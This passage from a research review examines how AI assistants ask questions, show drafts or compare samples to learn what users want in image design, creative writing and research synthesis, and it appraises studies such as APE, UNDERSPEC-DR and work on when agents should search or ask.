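Kim and colleagues built a simulator of users who discover what they want along the way. Each simulated user has a tree of wants that runs from general to specific, such as an animal, then a pet, then a cat. At first the user can express only the general ones. If asked "What type of pet?", the user replies vaguely, but a draft with a cat in it, or a direct suggestion of a cat, lets the user recognise and state the preference. Drafts and suggestions that come close also help a little. Kim and colleagues then trained models with a reward for each want the user discovered.

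Before any training, two models were told to help users work out what they wanted. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B offered concrete options, and its discovery score in creative writing rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B mainly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, and its score in a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. This result follows largely from how the simulator works, and it favours any specific suggestion, whether a draft or a sentence, over vague questions. A study with 75 people provides more independent evidence. Participants were more satisfied with the trained models and finished writing tasks sooner, but the study compared whole models and didn't test drafts against questions.

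The simulated users' trees are fixed in advance, so a model can only uncover preferences they already have. If real users build their preferences out of whatever the assistant shows them, the same training reward would also reinforce planting a preference, as a leading question can. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model the discovery of preferences and not their construction.

Whether an assistant should show samples or ask in words depends on how many users can describe what they want and how long the samples take to read. Suppose users are equally likely to want a comic or a solemn tone, and 40% can describe the one they want. Asking in words is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, or 0.15 after a penalty of 0.05. If the assistant instead shows a short opening in each tone, and 90% of users pick the one that suits them, the question is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.40, or 0.25 after a penalty of 0.15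 for the extra reading. In this example, showing samples is better unless more than 60% of users can describe the tone they want.

A single complete draft can reveal little about what a user wants if the user only accepts or rejects it. Suppose the draft settles five independent 50/50 choices and the user accepts it only when all five are right. The chance of acceptance is 1 in 32, so a yes or no provides just 0.2 bits because the answer is almost certainly no. Two samples that differ only in tone can provide a full bit. But if the user can point to each thing that is wrong with the draft, it can provide all 5 bits, more than any single yes/no question. A rough draft is therefore most useful when users can react to its parts, and a contrasting pair is most useful when they can say only which version they prefer. REVOIR counts users' corrections to a draft as a benefit of writing first.

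A draft can bias the user by becoming their starting point, much as the size of the prize did for the gamblers. Suppose a user would have settled on three minutes if they had thought about the speech alone. After reading a five-minute draft, they ask for something "a bit shorter" and are happy with four. The assistant then records a preference for four minutes that its own draft helped to create. Slovic's evidence concerns prices, so it is uncertain how large the effect is for drafts. But he expects people to construct preferences mainly when a decision is complex and unfamiliar, which suggests that the users who most need a draft are also the most easily swayed by it.

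The order of questions can limit the damage. The assistant can first ask for facts the user already knows, such as the length of the slot, and invite them to describe a speech they enjoyed. If it then shows samples, it can choose ones on either side of its best guess, though this may draw the user towards the middle. A developer can measure the effect of order by randomly assigning users to see either the short version or the long one first. If the two groups end up wanting different lengths, the difference comes from the order rather than from what they wanted beforehand.

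## Does choosing questions this way improve design work?

Pictures are the easiest samples to compare because a user can take them in at a glance. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) uses picture questions to help people who can't describe the image they want. Its method, APE, also calculates which question to ask, so the paper tests whether that calculation improves a design.

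### A list that grows

APE keeps a list of visual requirements, such as "style: watercolour", starting with those in the user's request. If the user types "a golf-themed invitation" for the retirement party, the list starts with one entry, the theme. A language model reads the list and proposes other features that might matter, such as the main image, the colour palette and the lettering. Its proposals change as the list grows. For a portrait, it might propose the direction of the person's gaze, which would make no sense for a landscape.

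The model also writes several complete descriptions of images the user might want, all consistent with the list. APE uses these as its sampled hypotheses. If six out of ten have a green palette, the probability of green is 0.6. APE then drafts multiple-choice questions about the features that are still open and asks the one that scores highest. In the tests, it compared up to five questions with up to five options each.

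The user sees a labelled picture for each option. APE generates the pictures with the same random seed and changes only the part of the prompt about the feature in question, so they differ mainly in that feature, such as palette. The user clicks one, or picks "Other" and types an answer. APE adds the answer to the list, and the model samples new descriptions. The user can also edit the list directly, or ask for a finished image at any time. A language model then turns the list into a detailed prompt for the image generator.

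### Between EIG and VoI

The score for a question about feature v is

score(v) = −α(v) Σ p(s) log p(s)

where the sum runs over the feature's possible values s, and α(v) is how much the feature affects the final result. The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the feature. If the user's answer is certain to settle the feature, this entropy is also the question's EIG, so APE's score is EIG multiplied by importance.

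The multiplication corrects EIG's error in the retirement speech example. The tone question would score 0.72 × 1 = 0.72 and the quotation question 1 × 0.02 = 0.02, so APE would select the tone question, as VoI would.

The score can still disagree with VoI. Suppose the invitation is equally likely to be upright or sideways, while the palette is green with probability 0.6 and one of four other colours with probability 0.1 each. Both features matter equally, and a wrong guess about either scores 0. Entropy is 1.77 bits for the palette and 1 bit for the orientation, so APE selects the palette question. But the assistant's best guess is wrong 50% of the time for orientation and only 40% of the time for palette, so the orientation question has the higher VoI, 0.5 compared with 0.4. Entropy also depends on how many ways a guess could be wrong, which doesn't matter here because every wrong guess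 scores 0.

The score isn't in units of utility either, so APE can't subtract the burden of a question from it, and the user decides when to stop.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the formula assumes reliable answers. This assumption made "Do you like surprises?" look informative when it wasn't. Pictures probably help, because users can see what each option means. But someone might pick the green invitation because its golfer looks better, and APE would record a preference for green. Using the same random seed for every picture reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

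### What the benchmarks show

Wen and colleagues tested APE on two sets of design tasks with simulated users. DesignBench has 30 everyday cases, including cartoons and artistic photographs, and the simulated user answered questions by looking at a target image. The second set was 29 professional tasks from IDEA-Bench, such as posters, logos and interiors, and the simulated user answered from a full written description. Each conversation had up to 15 rounds of questions.

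They compared APE with the user's original prompt, with a prompt that a language model had improved without asking questions, and with a language model that chose its own questions. Only the last comparison tests the score. The table gives results for IDEA-Bench. The first two measures compare the generated image with the target image, and the third compares it with the written description.

| Measure | Original prompt | Improved without asking | Model chooses its own questions | APE |
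|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.471 | 0.513 | 0.596 | 0.613 |
| DreamSim | 0.554 | 0.557 | 0.611 | 0.621 |
| VQAScore | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.674 | 0.678 |

Asking questions made the images more like the target. APE raised the DINOv2 score by 0.142, or 30%, but a model choosing its own questions raised it by 0.125. APE's calculation therefore accounts for 0.017, about an eighth of the gain. For DreamSim, it accounts for 0.010 of the 0.067 improvement.

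These differences are small compared with the 95% intervals (±0.14 for DINOv2 and ±0.09 for DreamSim), so the intervals for the two questioning methods overlap almost completely. Both methods worked on the same cases, so a case-by-case comparison might still reveal a difference, but the published tables don't include that comparison.

On DesignBench, APE led by 0.003 on DINOv2 and 0.018 on DreamSim. Across both benchmarks, it scored best on eight of ten measures. The model that chose its own questions scored best on the other two, which compare the wording of the final prompt with the target description.

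The results for separate kinds of design are also mixed. IDEA-Bench covers nine kinds, which gives 18 comparisons on the two measures of image similarity. APE beat the model that chose its own questions in 11 of them, while two equally good methods would each win about nine. APE was ahead on both measures for architecture, interiors and paintings, and behind on both for business cards. Wen and colleagues suggest that a business card leaves few decisions open, so the choice of question matters little. That would explain a tie better than a loss, but there were only about three cases of each kind, so either result could be due to chance.

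The best evidence for the score is how quickly the images improved. Wen and colleagues' graphs of DreamSim similarity show APE taking a lead in the early rounds, especially on IDEA-Bench. A good selection rule should help most in those rounds, since after 15 questions both methods have probably covered most of the important features. A user who will answer only three or four questions might therefore gain more from APE than the final scores suggest.

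The size of the benefit from asking also depends on the test. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduced DesignBench to test assistants that keep a graph of the objects an image might contain, with probabilities for their attributes and relations. One version picked questions using estimates of importance and likelihood, and another had a language model choose questions based on the graph. Across three benchmarks, images made with these assistants had at least twice the VQAScore of images made without questions. In Wen and colleagues' test, the original DesignBench prompts already scored 0.891 out of 1, so no method could have improved on them by more than about 12%.

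### People with their own ideas

Wen and colleagues then recruited 128 people online and gave each of them one of eight tasks, such as designing a team logo or an outfit they would like to wear. Participants came up with their own ideas. For up to 15 minutes, half used APE and half wrote and revised their own prompts. Afterwards they rated how well the system had supported what they wanted, on four scales from 1 to 7. The APE group's ratings added up to 21.84 on average, 19.8% higher than the other group's 18.23.

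The study called this "perceived alignment", but several of the statements were about the help participants received, such as "The system helped me clarify what I wanted from the image" and "The system helped me provide the right input". A participant could agree with both and still be disappointed by the image. Some said the options had shown them preferences they hadn't considered, so part of the benefit may have come from forming an intent as they answered. Participants used their own ideas, so there was no target image to check the results against.

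The 19.8% is good evidence that people prefer the whole APE system to writing prompts by hand. It can't show which part they liked, because the manual group had no questions, sample pictures, editable list or automatic prompt writing. The study had no group whose questions a model chose without using the score, and no group that got APE's questions in words only.

The study was probably too small to detect the effect of the score anyway. If the score accounted for an eighth of the improvement, as it did for DINOv2, the difference would be about 0.45 points. Individual totals in the APE group had a standard deviation of about 3.3, so a study would need more than 800 people in each group to detect that difference four times out of five, and this one had 64.

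APE users generated fewer images before they were satisfied, an average of 4.9 compared with 8.1 in the other group. But they also answered about 10.6 questions each, and each question came with several pictures of its own. The two groups didn't differ significantly in the workload they reported. APE users rated 53% of the questions as useful.

The logs also provide rare evidence of how well a language model's options cover what people want. Participants picked "Other" in only 31 of 676 answers, and 46 of the 64 never picked it. Wen and colleagues note that this could mean the options were good or that typing was too much trouble. However, participants also typed 98 new requirements directly into the list. Counting both, they typed about one in six of the preferences they supplied and chose the rest from the options. This count excludes any preference they didn't bother to type.

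Among people who wrote their own prompts, frequent users of image generators gave an average rating of 19.7, and occasional users gave 17.6. With APE, both groups averaged about 21.8. APE may help beginners most, but the difference in benefit wasn't statistically significant. The study provides little evidence about professional designers, because only 27 of the 128 participants did any design work at least once a week.

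### Tests that change only the questioner

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) compared two questioners in a test with real users. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to ask about images. In training, they took a detailed description of a photograph, hid up to 15 details, and had the model question a simulated user who knew the full description. The model then wrote its own description, and its reward was the share of the hidden details it included.

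This reward approximately measures VoI for a whole conversation. Suppose the model could guess 20% of the hidden details from the request alone, 50% after one question and 80% after two. Each question is worth 30 percentage points, and their total value of 60 points is the final share minus the starting share. The starting share doesn't depend on what the model asks, so a model trained to maximize the final share also learns to maximize the total value of its questions, without ever calculating a question's value during a conversation.

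When allowed one question per hidden detail, the trained model recovered 78% of the details and the untrained model 28%. When they couldn't ask questions, the trained model recovered 14% and the untrained model 15%. Training therefore improved the model's questions or its use of the answers, but not its ability to guess details without asking.

M R and colleagues then had 76 people each try to recreate six photographs, three with each model. Participants wrote a prompt while looking at the photograph and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked.

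| Average per image | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words read and written in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained model roughly doubled the improvement with fewer questions. Both gains are small on a scale where identical images score 1, and M R and colleagues didn't show that people would be more satisfied with the higher-scoring images. The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer, and when the researchers checked its conversations with simulated users, 31% of the answers revealed two or more hidden details. It may have done better partly by asking broader questions, which is sensible but different from choosing well among equally broad ones.

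This is nevertheless stronger evidence about questioning than Wen and colleagues' user study, because both groups of conversations used the same base model, instructions and image generator. It is weaker evidence on whether VoI is better than EIG. When the task is to copy a photograph, nearly every missing detail matters, so a question's value is nearly the same as the information it provides. In the simulated tests, weighting the details by importance barely changed the results. Participants could also look at the photograph throughout, while most people who commission a design have no finished version to consult.

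Sun, Feng and colleagues (2025) directly tested a rule based on information in *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning*. They trained versions of the same small model to ask about scientific diagrams, such as the number of components and how they connect. They estimated starting beliefs about each attribute from how often each value appeared in 1,000 published diagrams. One version of the model was rewarded by the entropy of the attributes that an answer settled, while another received one point for every attribute, however predictable.

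| | Entropy reward | Counting reward |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per conversation | 20.3 | 13.6 |
| Total information gained | 120.5 bits | 97.1 bits |
| Quality score for the diagram | 0.76 | 0.63 |

Better questions can't account for all of the improvement in the diagrams, because the entropy version also asked roughly 50% more questions. But it had gained an average of 99 bits by its tenth question, more than the counting version gained in an entire conversation. So the entropy reward seems to have taught the model to ask more informative questions, although the reward itself measured information. The comparison used simulated users. Sun and colleagues also tried the entropy version with ten real people, but they didn't try the counting version with real people.

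They left out importance weights, arguing that attributes which vary more between diagrams automatically get more weight. But if published diagrams use many colours and only a few layouts, the model will learn to favour questions about colour, even for a user who cares mainly about layout.

The effort of answering can matter as much as the information. *Agentic Model Predictive Questioning Control in Visual Design*, a 2026 conference paper on web pages and banner advertisements, describes a method that plans several questions ahead and favours formats that are easy to answer, such as yes/no questions. The method produced better-aligned designs with less estimated effort than asking only multiple-choice questions or only open ones. A language model supplied both the answers and the estimates of effort. In contrast, M R and colleagues' trained model asked fewer yes/no questions and received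 longer answers, and real people finished sooner. Yes/no questions are easier to answer than open ones, but a user may have to answer many more of them.

*Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) studied software that asks users to make decisions while it generates an interface, and found that a request's usefulness depended on what was being decided, when the request appeared and who saw it. APE's score accounts only for what is being decided. A question about button colours has the same entropy and importance whether it interrupts the user before anything is on the screen or appears beside a nearly finished page.

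### Sliders instead of questions

Preferential Bayesian optimization asks the user to compare designs instead of answering verbal questions. It treats a design as a set of sliders, such as hue, contrast and margin width, and uses the comparisons to search for the best setting. *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (2020) explains that people can't reliably rate a design with a number, especially when they don't yet have a clear goal, so it is better to ask which of several designs they prefer.

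The method keeps a statistical model of the user's utility, with an estimate and a margin of uncertainty for every slider setting. When the user prefers one setting to another, the estimate rises for the preferred setting and falls for the other. Estimates for nearby settings shift in the same direction, with hardly any effect on distant ones.

Suppose the invitation has a single slider for how warm its colours are, from 0 to 100. The user's favourite setting so far is 60, with a utility of about 0.70. The model estimates a utility of 0.69 for 65, with a standard deviation of 0.02 because 65 is close to 60. It estimates 0.60 for 85, with a standard deviation of 0.30 because the user has seen nothing like that setting. The method has to select one of these two settings to show alongside 60.

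A common rule is to pick the setting with the highest expected improvement. This is the average amount by which the new setting would beat the favourite, counting a worse setting as 0 because the user can keep the favourite. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the expected improvement is 0.004 for 65 and 0.076 for 85. The method therefore shows 85, although 85 has the lower estimate. If the user likes it, 85 becomes the favourite. If not, the model lowers its estimates for very warm colours and picks another setting.

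Expected improvement is a form of VoI. If the user compares the two designs reliably and the assistant then uses the one they prefer, the comparison of 60 with 85 is worth 0.076. The user doesn't have to say how much better one is, because the assistant only needs to know which to use.

This works for colour and layout because similar settings look similar, so one comparison provides information about many designs the user hasn't seen. But there is no useful halfway point between concepts such as a golfer on the invitation and a photograph of the office, and knowing that a user dislikes the golfer doesn't help much in predicting whether they will like the photograph. Someone also has to choose the sliders in advance. If none of them controls whether the colleague appears in the picture, no number of comparisons will reveal that the user wants the colleague there. APE can propose the colleague's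 presence as a new feature, but only if the language model generates it.

Within those limits, the approach has a long record in design. *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Designing Interaction Techniques* (2022) lists earlier uses of Bayesian optimization, including adjusting the look of animations and finding fonts that people can read faster. It also notes that researchers did not clearly understand how designers experience working this way. *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (2025) uses preferences from earlier tasks to speed up the first few comparisons, when the model would otherwise have almost no data.

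*Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design* (2025) involves designers in the optimization and adds a requirement for how often people click on the advertisement. The constraint changes which comparisons are worth making. If neither of two banners would attract enough clicks, learning which one the designer prefers has little value, even if they look very different to the designer.

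Two newer methods have users react to pictures but replace the sliders with prompts. *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* uses human raters' choices to identify types of user, then chooses a varied set of expanded prompts to illustrate at each turn. In *Preference-Guided Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2026), users pick the images they prefer while a program works out how to rewrite the prompt. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method struggles to recover a key element, such as the main object, if the first prompt leaves it out. M R and colleagues suggest using questions to supply the missing elements and choices between images to refine the rest, but nobody has yet tested this combination.

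## What is known about creative writing and research synthesis?

No published study appears to have tested EIG or VoI over sampled preferences with real users on either creative writing or research synthesis. Three methods come close. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues calculate VoI, but they tested it with simulated users on factual questions and breakfasts. Yang and colleagues measure information gain over finished answers, not over what the user might want. Real people answered APE's questions, but the task was making pictures.

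Studies of text tasks have examined whether asking the user questions helps and which missing details do the most harm. They give some idea of what a VoI calculation would have to get right.

### Documents written with and without answers

For *Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience*, Tix (2024) built a website where people could request a one-page document, such as a letter, a report or a poem. A language model asked three questions, then wrote two versions, one using the answers and one using only the original request. The site showed the two versions side by side, unlabeled and in random order. Sixty-five people judged 71 pairs. They preferred the version that used their answers in 41 pairs, preferred the other in 25, and had no preference in five.

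Tix reports a p-value of 0.028, but this seems to count only results that favour asking. Counting equally lopsided results in either direction gives roughly 0.07, so the evidence is only suggestive.

Participants could then revise both versions with up to three more instructions each. They did so for 36 pairs, preferring the version based on their answers in 18 cases and the other in 13. Some commented that the weaker document had caught up. This fits REVOIR's assumption that a correction can partly replace a question, though with only 36 pairs the study could easily have missed a real difference.

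The benefit also depended on which model wrote the document. Among revised documents, people still favoured the version written with answers when GPT-4 wrote it, but favoured the version without them when the weaker GPT-3.5 did. They found GPT-3.5's questions at least as thought-provoking as GPT-4's, so Tix suggests that GPT-4 made better use of the answers. If so, an assistant should estimate VoI using drafts from the model that will write the final document. The models in this study are now old, and a stronger one may use answers better but may also guess better without them.

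In their comments, participants preferred questions that made them think to questions that collected facts. Those in a pilot study saw little point in "What is the name of your organization?" because they could fill in the name afterwards. In VoI terms, there is no reason to ask early for a detail that is just as easy to add later. Tix therefore told the model to write more insightful questions for the main study, and 49 of the 65 participants agreed that answering had made them think about their request in new ways. Everyone in the main study got questions of this kind, so the evidence for the preference is what participants said, not a comparison of documents made with the two kinds of question.

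*StepWrite* (2025) describes a system that helps people compose emails by voice. It asked 25 participants 375 questions, and they answered about 88%. Human coders compared the questions with the finished emails and found that 78% had led directly to content that survived all the user's revisions. Questions were indispensable more often when people were replying to an email than when they were writing a new invitation. Survival shows that a question was relevant, but not how valuable the question was. The date of a party, for example, will survive every revision, but the user might well have included it without being asked.

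### Training a model to ask before it writes

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, used writing tasks, such as a lesson plan for seven-year-olds, from 266 professionals in 25 fields. They showed a model the goal and the facts but hid the recommended procedure and the description of what the finished document should contain. The model could ask a simulated user up to five questions. GPT-4o then wrote the document, and a judge checked it against a list of items from the hidden description.

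In training, a question earned 1 point if the simulated user needed at least one hidden sentence to answer it, and 0 otherwise. The trained model was a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Documents met 65% of the items on average with its questions, compared with 50% with questions from the same model before training and 51% with GPT-4o's own questions. GPT-4o wrote the documents in every case, so the improvement must have come from the questions. Having the models imitate invented conversations instead made them slightly worse, at 46% and 47%.

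The benefit of asking questions varied by field. In social science, the score rose from 46% with no questions to 83% with the trained model's questions, but in technology it rose only from 41% to 53%. Huang and colleagues suggest that technical tasks are more procedural, which would leave less for the user to explain.

The reward measures whether a question uncovers something new, not how much the discovery improves the document. Huang and colleagues give the example of a policy brief on hospital readmissions, where one question is about citation style and another is about which patients and what period matter to the brief's users. They argue that only the second kind of question changes what a good brief contains, yet both questions would earn 1 point if the hidden text mentioned both topics. A VoI method would have to predict how the resulting briefs would differ.

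The reward also gives no credit to a question that inspires the user but has no answer in the hidden text. Huang and colleagues noticed this and asked three people with graduate-level backgrounds to compare 30 pairs of outputs, judging how much the questions would help in a brainstorming session. The judges preferred the trained model's questions in 62% of comparisons and those of OpenAI's o3-mini in 20%. They preferred the outlines written after the trained model's questions in 50% and the alternatives in 22%. None of the judges had needed the documents, so they could assess whether a question sounded inspiring but not whether it led them to ask for something better.

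### Learning a reader's taste without asking

An assistant with a record of what someone liked before may not need to ask questions. In *PREFINE* (Ueda and Takayanagi, 2025), a language model reads a user's past ratings of stories or films and writes a description of their taste. It turns this description into a rubric of three to five criteria for judging stories on that user's behalf. It then scores a draft against the rubric and suggests changes, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds.

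Fourteen graduate students tested PREFINE on their own tastes. Each supplied ratings and comments, then read three stories for each of four premises and rated how well each story matched their tastes. PREFINE's stories averaged 7.8 out of 10. When the students ranked each set of three, PREFINE's stories had an average rank of 1.35, compared with 1.98 for stories revised using a fixed rubric of general quality and 2.67 for stories from a model that simply had the past ratings in its prompt.

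It is less certain that the personal rubric was responsible, because the students didn't see a version of PREFINE without one. In an automatic test on long plots, a model acting as judge chose the full method over a version without the rubric 69% of the time. Removing the description of the user's taste but keeping the rubric made no difference. However, the judge's choice changed in about half of the comparisons on these plots when the two plots swapped places, and Ueda and Takayanagi discarded those cases. On shorter film plots, the versions without a rubric scored just as well.

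If the approach works, it reduces the value of asking, because the first draft is already closer to what the user likes. It could also supply preference hypotheses: a model could write several rubrics that all fit someone's past ratings, and the assistant could ask about the points where those rubrics would lead to different stories. Ueda and Takayanagi propose letting users choose or adjust their rubrics, but they haven't tested this. The method also needs relevant ratings, which few people have for a task such as writing a retirement speech.

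### The value of surprise

Readers often enjoy something they didn't ask for. In Tix's pilot study, a common reason for rating the two versions equally was that the version with answers followed instructions more closely while the other brought in new ideas. Some of the new ideas were false, but others were welcome. At worst, the version with answers repeated the user's own words. Tix changed the prompt for the main study to also request original insights.

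The VoI formula can account for ideas that surprise the user, because utility can include anything the user would like about a draft. But such ideas are hard to score in a method like REVOIR, where a judge compares each draft with a description of what the user wants. That description is unlikely to include an idea the user would never have thought of.

Suppose the user would love the retirement speech to be written as a mock performance review, but no preference hypothesis mentions this idea. An unexpected idea like this adds 0.2 to the speech's utility. If the assistant writes without asking questions, the speech scores 0.60 for fit with the user's wishes and has a 50% chance of including such an idea, so its expected utility is 0.70. If the assistant asks three questions first, the fit rises to 0.75, but the assistant follows the answers so closely that the chance of an unexpected idea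 falls to 10%. The expected utility is then 0.77.

| | Write at once | Ask three questions first | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the user's wishes | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Expected benefit of surprise | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.07 |

A judge that scores only fit will estimate the value of the questions at 0.15, about twice their actual value. If the burden on the user of answering all three is 0.10, the assistant will ask them when it should have started writing.

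The judge can make the opposite mistake with a thought-provoking question. "What did he do that nobody else in the office would have done?" might remind the user of a good story. That answer would supply material for the speech rather than a preference about it. To value the question in advance, the assistant has to predict whether the user has a good story and how much it would improve the speech. A simulated user can invent a story, but the estimate will be wrong if real users' stories are usually better or worse than invented ones.

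Some of the benefit of asking questions may not appear in the document. One of Tix's participants said the questions would have been valuable "even if I were still writing the letter myself." A method that scores only the finished letter misses that benefit. The method could account for it by giving interesting questions a smaller penalty than dull ones, but someone would have to measure how much smaller it should be.

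Questions can also spoil a surprise, such as the villain's identity in a detective story. An assistant writing such a story can still ask how dark it should be, or which detective stories the user has enjoyed.

Adding surprise to the judge's criteria helps only partly. In one of the datasets Ueda and Takayanagi used, people compared plots on surprise, as well as on interest, characters and endings, so a judge can learn what tends to surprise readers. But the judge can't predict which surprises a user would like just from the fact that they like surprises. The safest measure is the reader's reaction to the finished story, which the assistant doesn't have when it decides whether to ask.

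### What vague research requests leave out

Research synthesis means combining findings from many sources into one report, usually with citations. Wen and colleagues (not the group that designed APE) built UNDERSPEC-DR, a test that measures how much worse a report gets when the query leaves out technical terms, limits on scope, or preferences about the answer.

The researchers took queries from three existing benchmarks and had a language model remove one kind of information at a time. To remove scope, it deleted details such as the period, place or population. It replaced technical terms with general words, such as "non-aspirin NSAIDs" with "pain relievers". To remove preferences, it deleted requests such as a comparison of strengths and weaknesses. Two of the researchers checked the edited queries. Three research agents answered the original and edited queries, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro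 scored every answer against what the original query required.

The table gives average scores for the three agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Full query | No preferences | No scope | No technical terms | None of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

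The columns aren't exactly comparable because not every query contained all three kinds of information. Wen and colleagues also compared full and shortened versions of the same queries. Across nine combinations of agent and benchmark, removing scope caused a statistically significant loss in seven, removing technical terms in seven, and removing preferences in four.

The VoI of a question that recovers a detail is roughly the score with the detail minus the score without it, before subtracting the burden of asking. On DeepResearch Bench, this difference is about 0.04 for scope and 0.01 for preferences. The junior researchers also left scope out of their own queries more often than preferences (45% of cases compared with 33%). If a developer had to choose one question for an agent to ask every user, multiplying each difference by how often the detail was missing would make a scope question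 worth two to eight times as much as a preference question, depending on the benchmark. The frequencies come from only three people, so the ratio is very rough, but the scope question is worth more on all three benchmarks.

Technical terms matter about as much as scope, but they are harder to ask users for. Someone who writes "pain relievers" may not know the name of the drug class they mean. An agent could instead offer a short list of classes with an example of each.

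Always asking about scope would still waste many questions. One query was about nebulized tranexamic acid, an inhaled drug that reduces bleeding, for patients whose tonsils had been removed. Without the mention of tonsils, one agent wrote largely about bleeding from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Another query was about methotrexate for moderate-to-severe eczema. Removing "moderate-to-severe" left the same agent's score at 1, because the answer covered severe cases anyway. A VoI calculation should favor asking only in the first case, provided it can predict how the report would change.

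Even when a query lacked all three kinds of information, the agents showed no sign of noticing in 48% to 93% of runs, depending on the agent and benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of these runs, and the other two agents in no more than 2%. Agents that noticed a gap usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions, their scores fell further than those of agents that noticed nothing, perhaps because the gaps they noticed were the most serious.

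Vague queries did not make the citations less accurate. When all three kinds of information were removed, the share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them went from 50% to 51% for one agent and from 71% to 69% for another, and neither change was statistically significant. The user may get a well-supported report on a slightly different subject, and checking its citations won't reveal the problem. For the same reason, a judge that mainly rewards good sourcing would give little credit for asking about scope.

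### Does taste matter so little?

Scope may matter more than taste in a research report, but these scores probably exaggerate the difference. The rubrics mostly list what an answer should cover, so the agent gets no credit for meeting a user's unstated preference for a sceptical tone or a two-page limit. The test of preferences was also more likely to miss a real effect, because only 27 of the ResearchQA queries contained a preference to remove, compared with 274 that contained a limit on scope.

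Interviews with readers suggest that presentation matters a good deal. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) introduces MyScholarQA, a research agent that learns about users from papers they choose. It proposes ways to tailor a report, such as adding a section on a particular method, and the user decides which to apply. Twenty-one computer science researchers used it in 90-minute interviews and were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. When they were dissatisfied with a report, they found it too vague in 38% of cases and wanted a different style or format in 25%.

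The interviews also suggest that a report can be too narrow. The most common complaint about the proposed actions, at 44%, was that they were too specific and would leave out useful information. An agent that learns about the tonsil operation and then excludes every other kind of surgery might miss evidence the user would have wanted.

Balepur and colleagues had already evaluated the agent with simulated users and a model as judge, and it had done well. That evaluation revealed none of the nine most common problems from the interviews. They then gave four language models the same information the participants had seen, along with six examples, and asked them to predict whether a participant had liked each output. No model did significantly better than always guessing "liked", which would have been right two-thirds of the time because the test set contained two liked outputs for every disliked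 one.

This is a serious problem for VoI, which depends on such predictions. Balepur and colleagues used models without special training and think a reward model trained on more data might do better. Until a judge can make such predictions, VoI estimates are more credible for questions about what a report should cover than about how it should read.

### Search or ask?

A research agent can look for missing information itself, an option a speechwriter often lacks. Asking the user can be much better than guessing and still not be worthwhile, if a search would reveal the same thing without troubling them. Wen and colleagues conclude that agents need to separate what more searching can resolve from what only the user can supply.

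Technical terms are usually in the literature, so a search may find them. Limits on scope and preferences about style usually aren't, though the user's own notes, emails or earlier reports may contain them. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this kind of search. Suppose the missing detail is in the user's records with probability p, and one search finds it with probability α if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

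q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

Each failed search makes it more likely that the records don't contain the detail. With p = 0.5 and α = 0.8, the chance of success is 40% for the first search, 13% for the second and 3% for the third.

Suppose the user asked about tranexamic acid without mentioning tonsils, and that knowing the right scope would raise the report's score by 0.16, about the average loss on ResearchQA. Each question carries a penalty of 0.05 and each search a penalty of 0.01. The first search has a 40% chance of making the question unnecessary, which saves 0.02 on average, so it is worthwhile. A second search would save only 0.007 on average, less than its penalty, so the agent should search once and then ask if it finds nothing. The average penalty for this plan is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.04, which leaves a net gain of 0.12. Asking at once leaves a gain of 0.11, which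 is much better than guessing but slightly worse than searching first.

Wang and colleagues also account for delay, which can favour asking early. While the agent waits for a reply, it can continue any work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can also keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. For the medical report, the agent might ask about the operation straight away and collect general facts about the drug while it waits.

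When one person supervises several agents, a question from one can also delay an answer to another. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that ranks each agent's question separately is always best. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average, and its costs were 18% to 31% lower than those of three standard rules for when to ask. Their model assumes that the probabilities are known, that answers are always correct and that a task can't be finished without the missing detail. The method can therefore help an agent decide how to get information, but the agent still needs VoI to decide whether the information is worth getting.

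Searching can also improve the agent's question. A quick search on tranexamic acid would find separate studies of tonsil operations, nosebleeds and bleeding from the lungs, which the agent could offer as options. These come from the literature, so they may include some that the model would seldom have generated on its own.

Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, provide some evidence for searching first and then asking. They added 463 ambiguities to 211 multi-step factual questions and tested agents on them. At the ambiguous steps, agents that searched and then asked went on to succeed 93% of the time, compared with 57% for those that guessed without much searching and 52% for those that searched repeatedly and then guessed. Repeated searches often turned up several candidates, but the results could not show which one the user meant.

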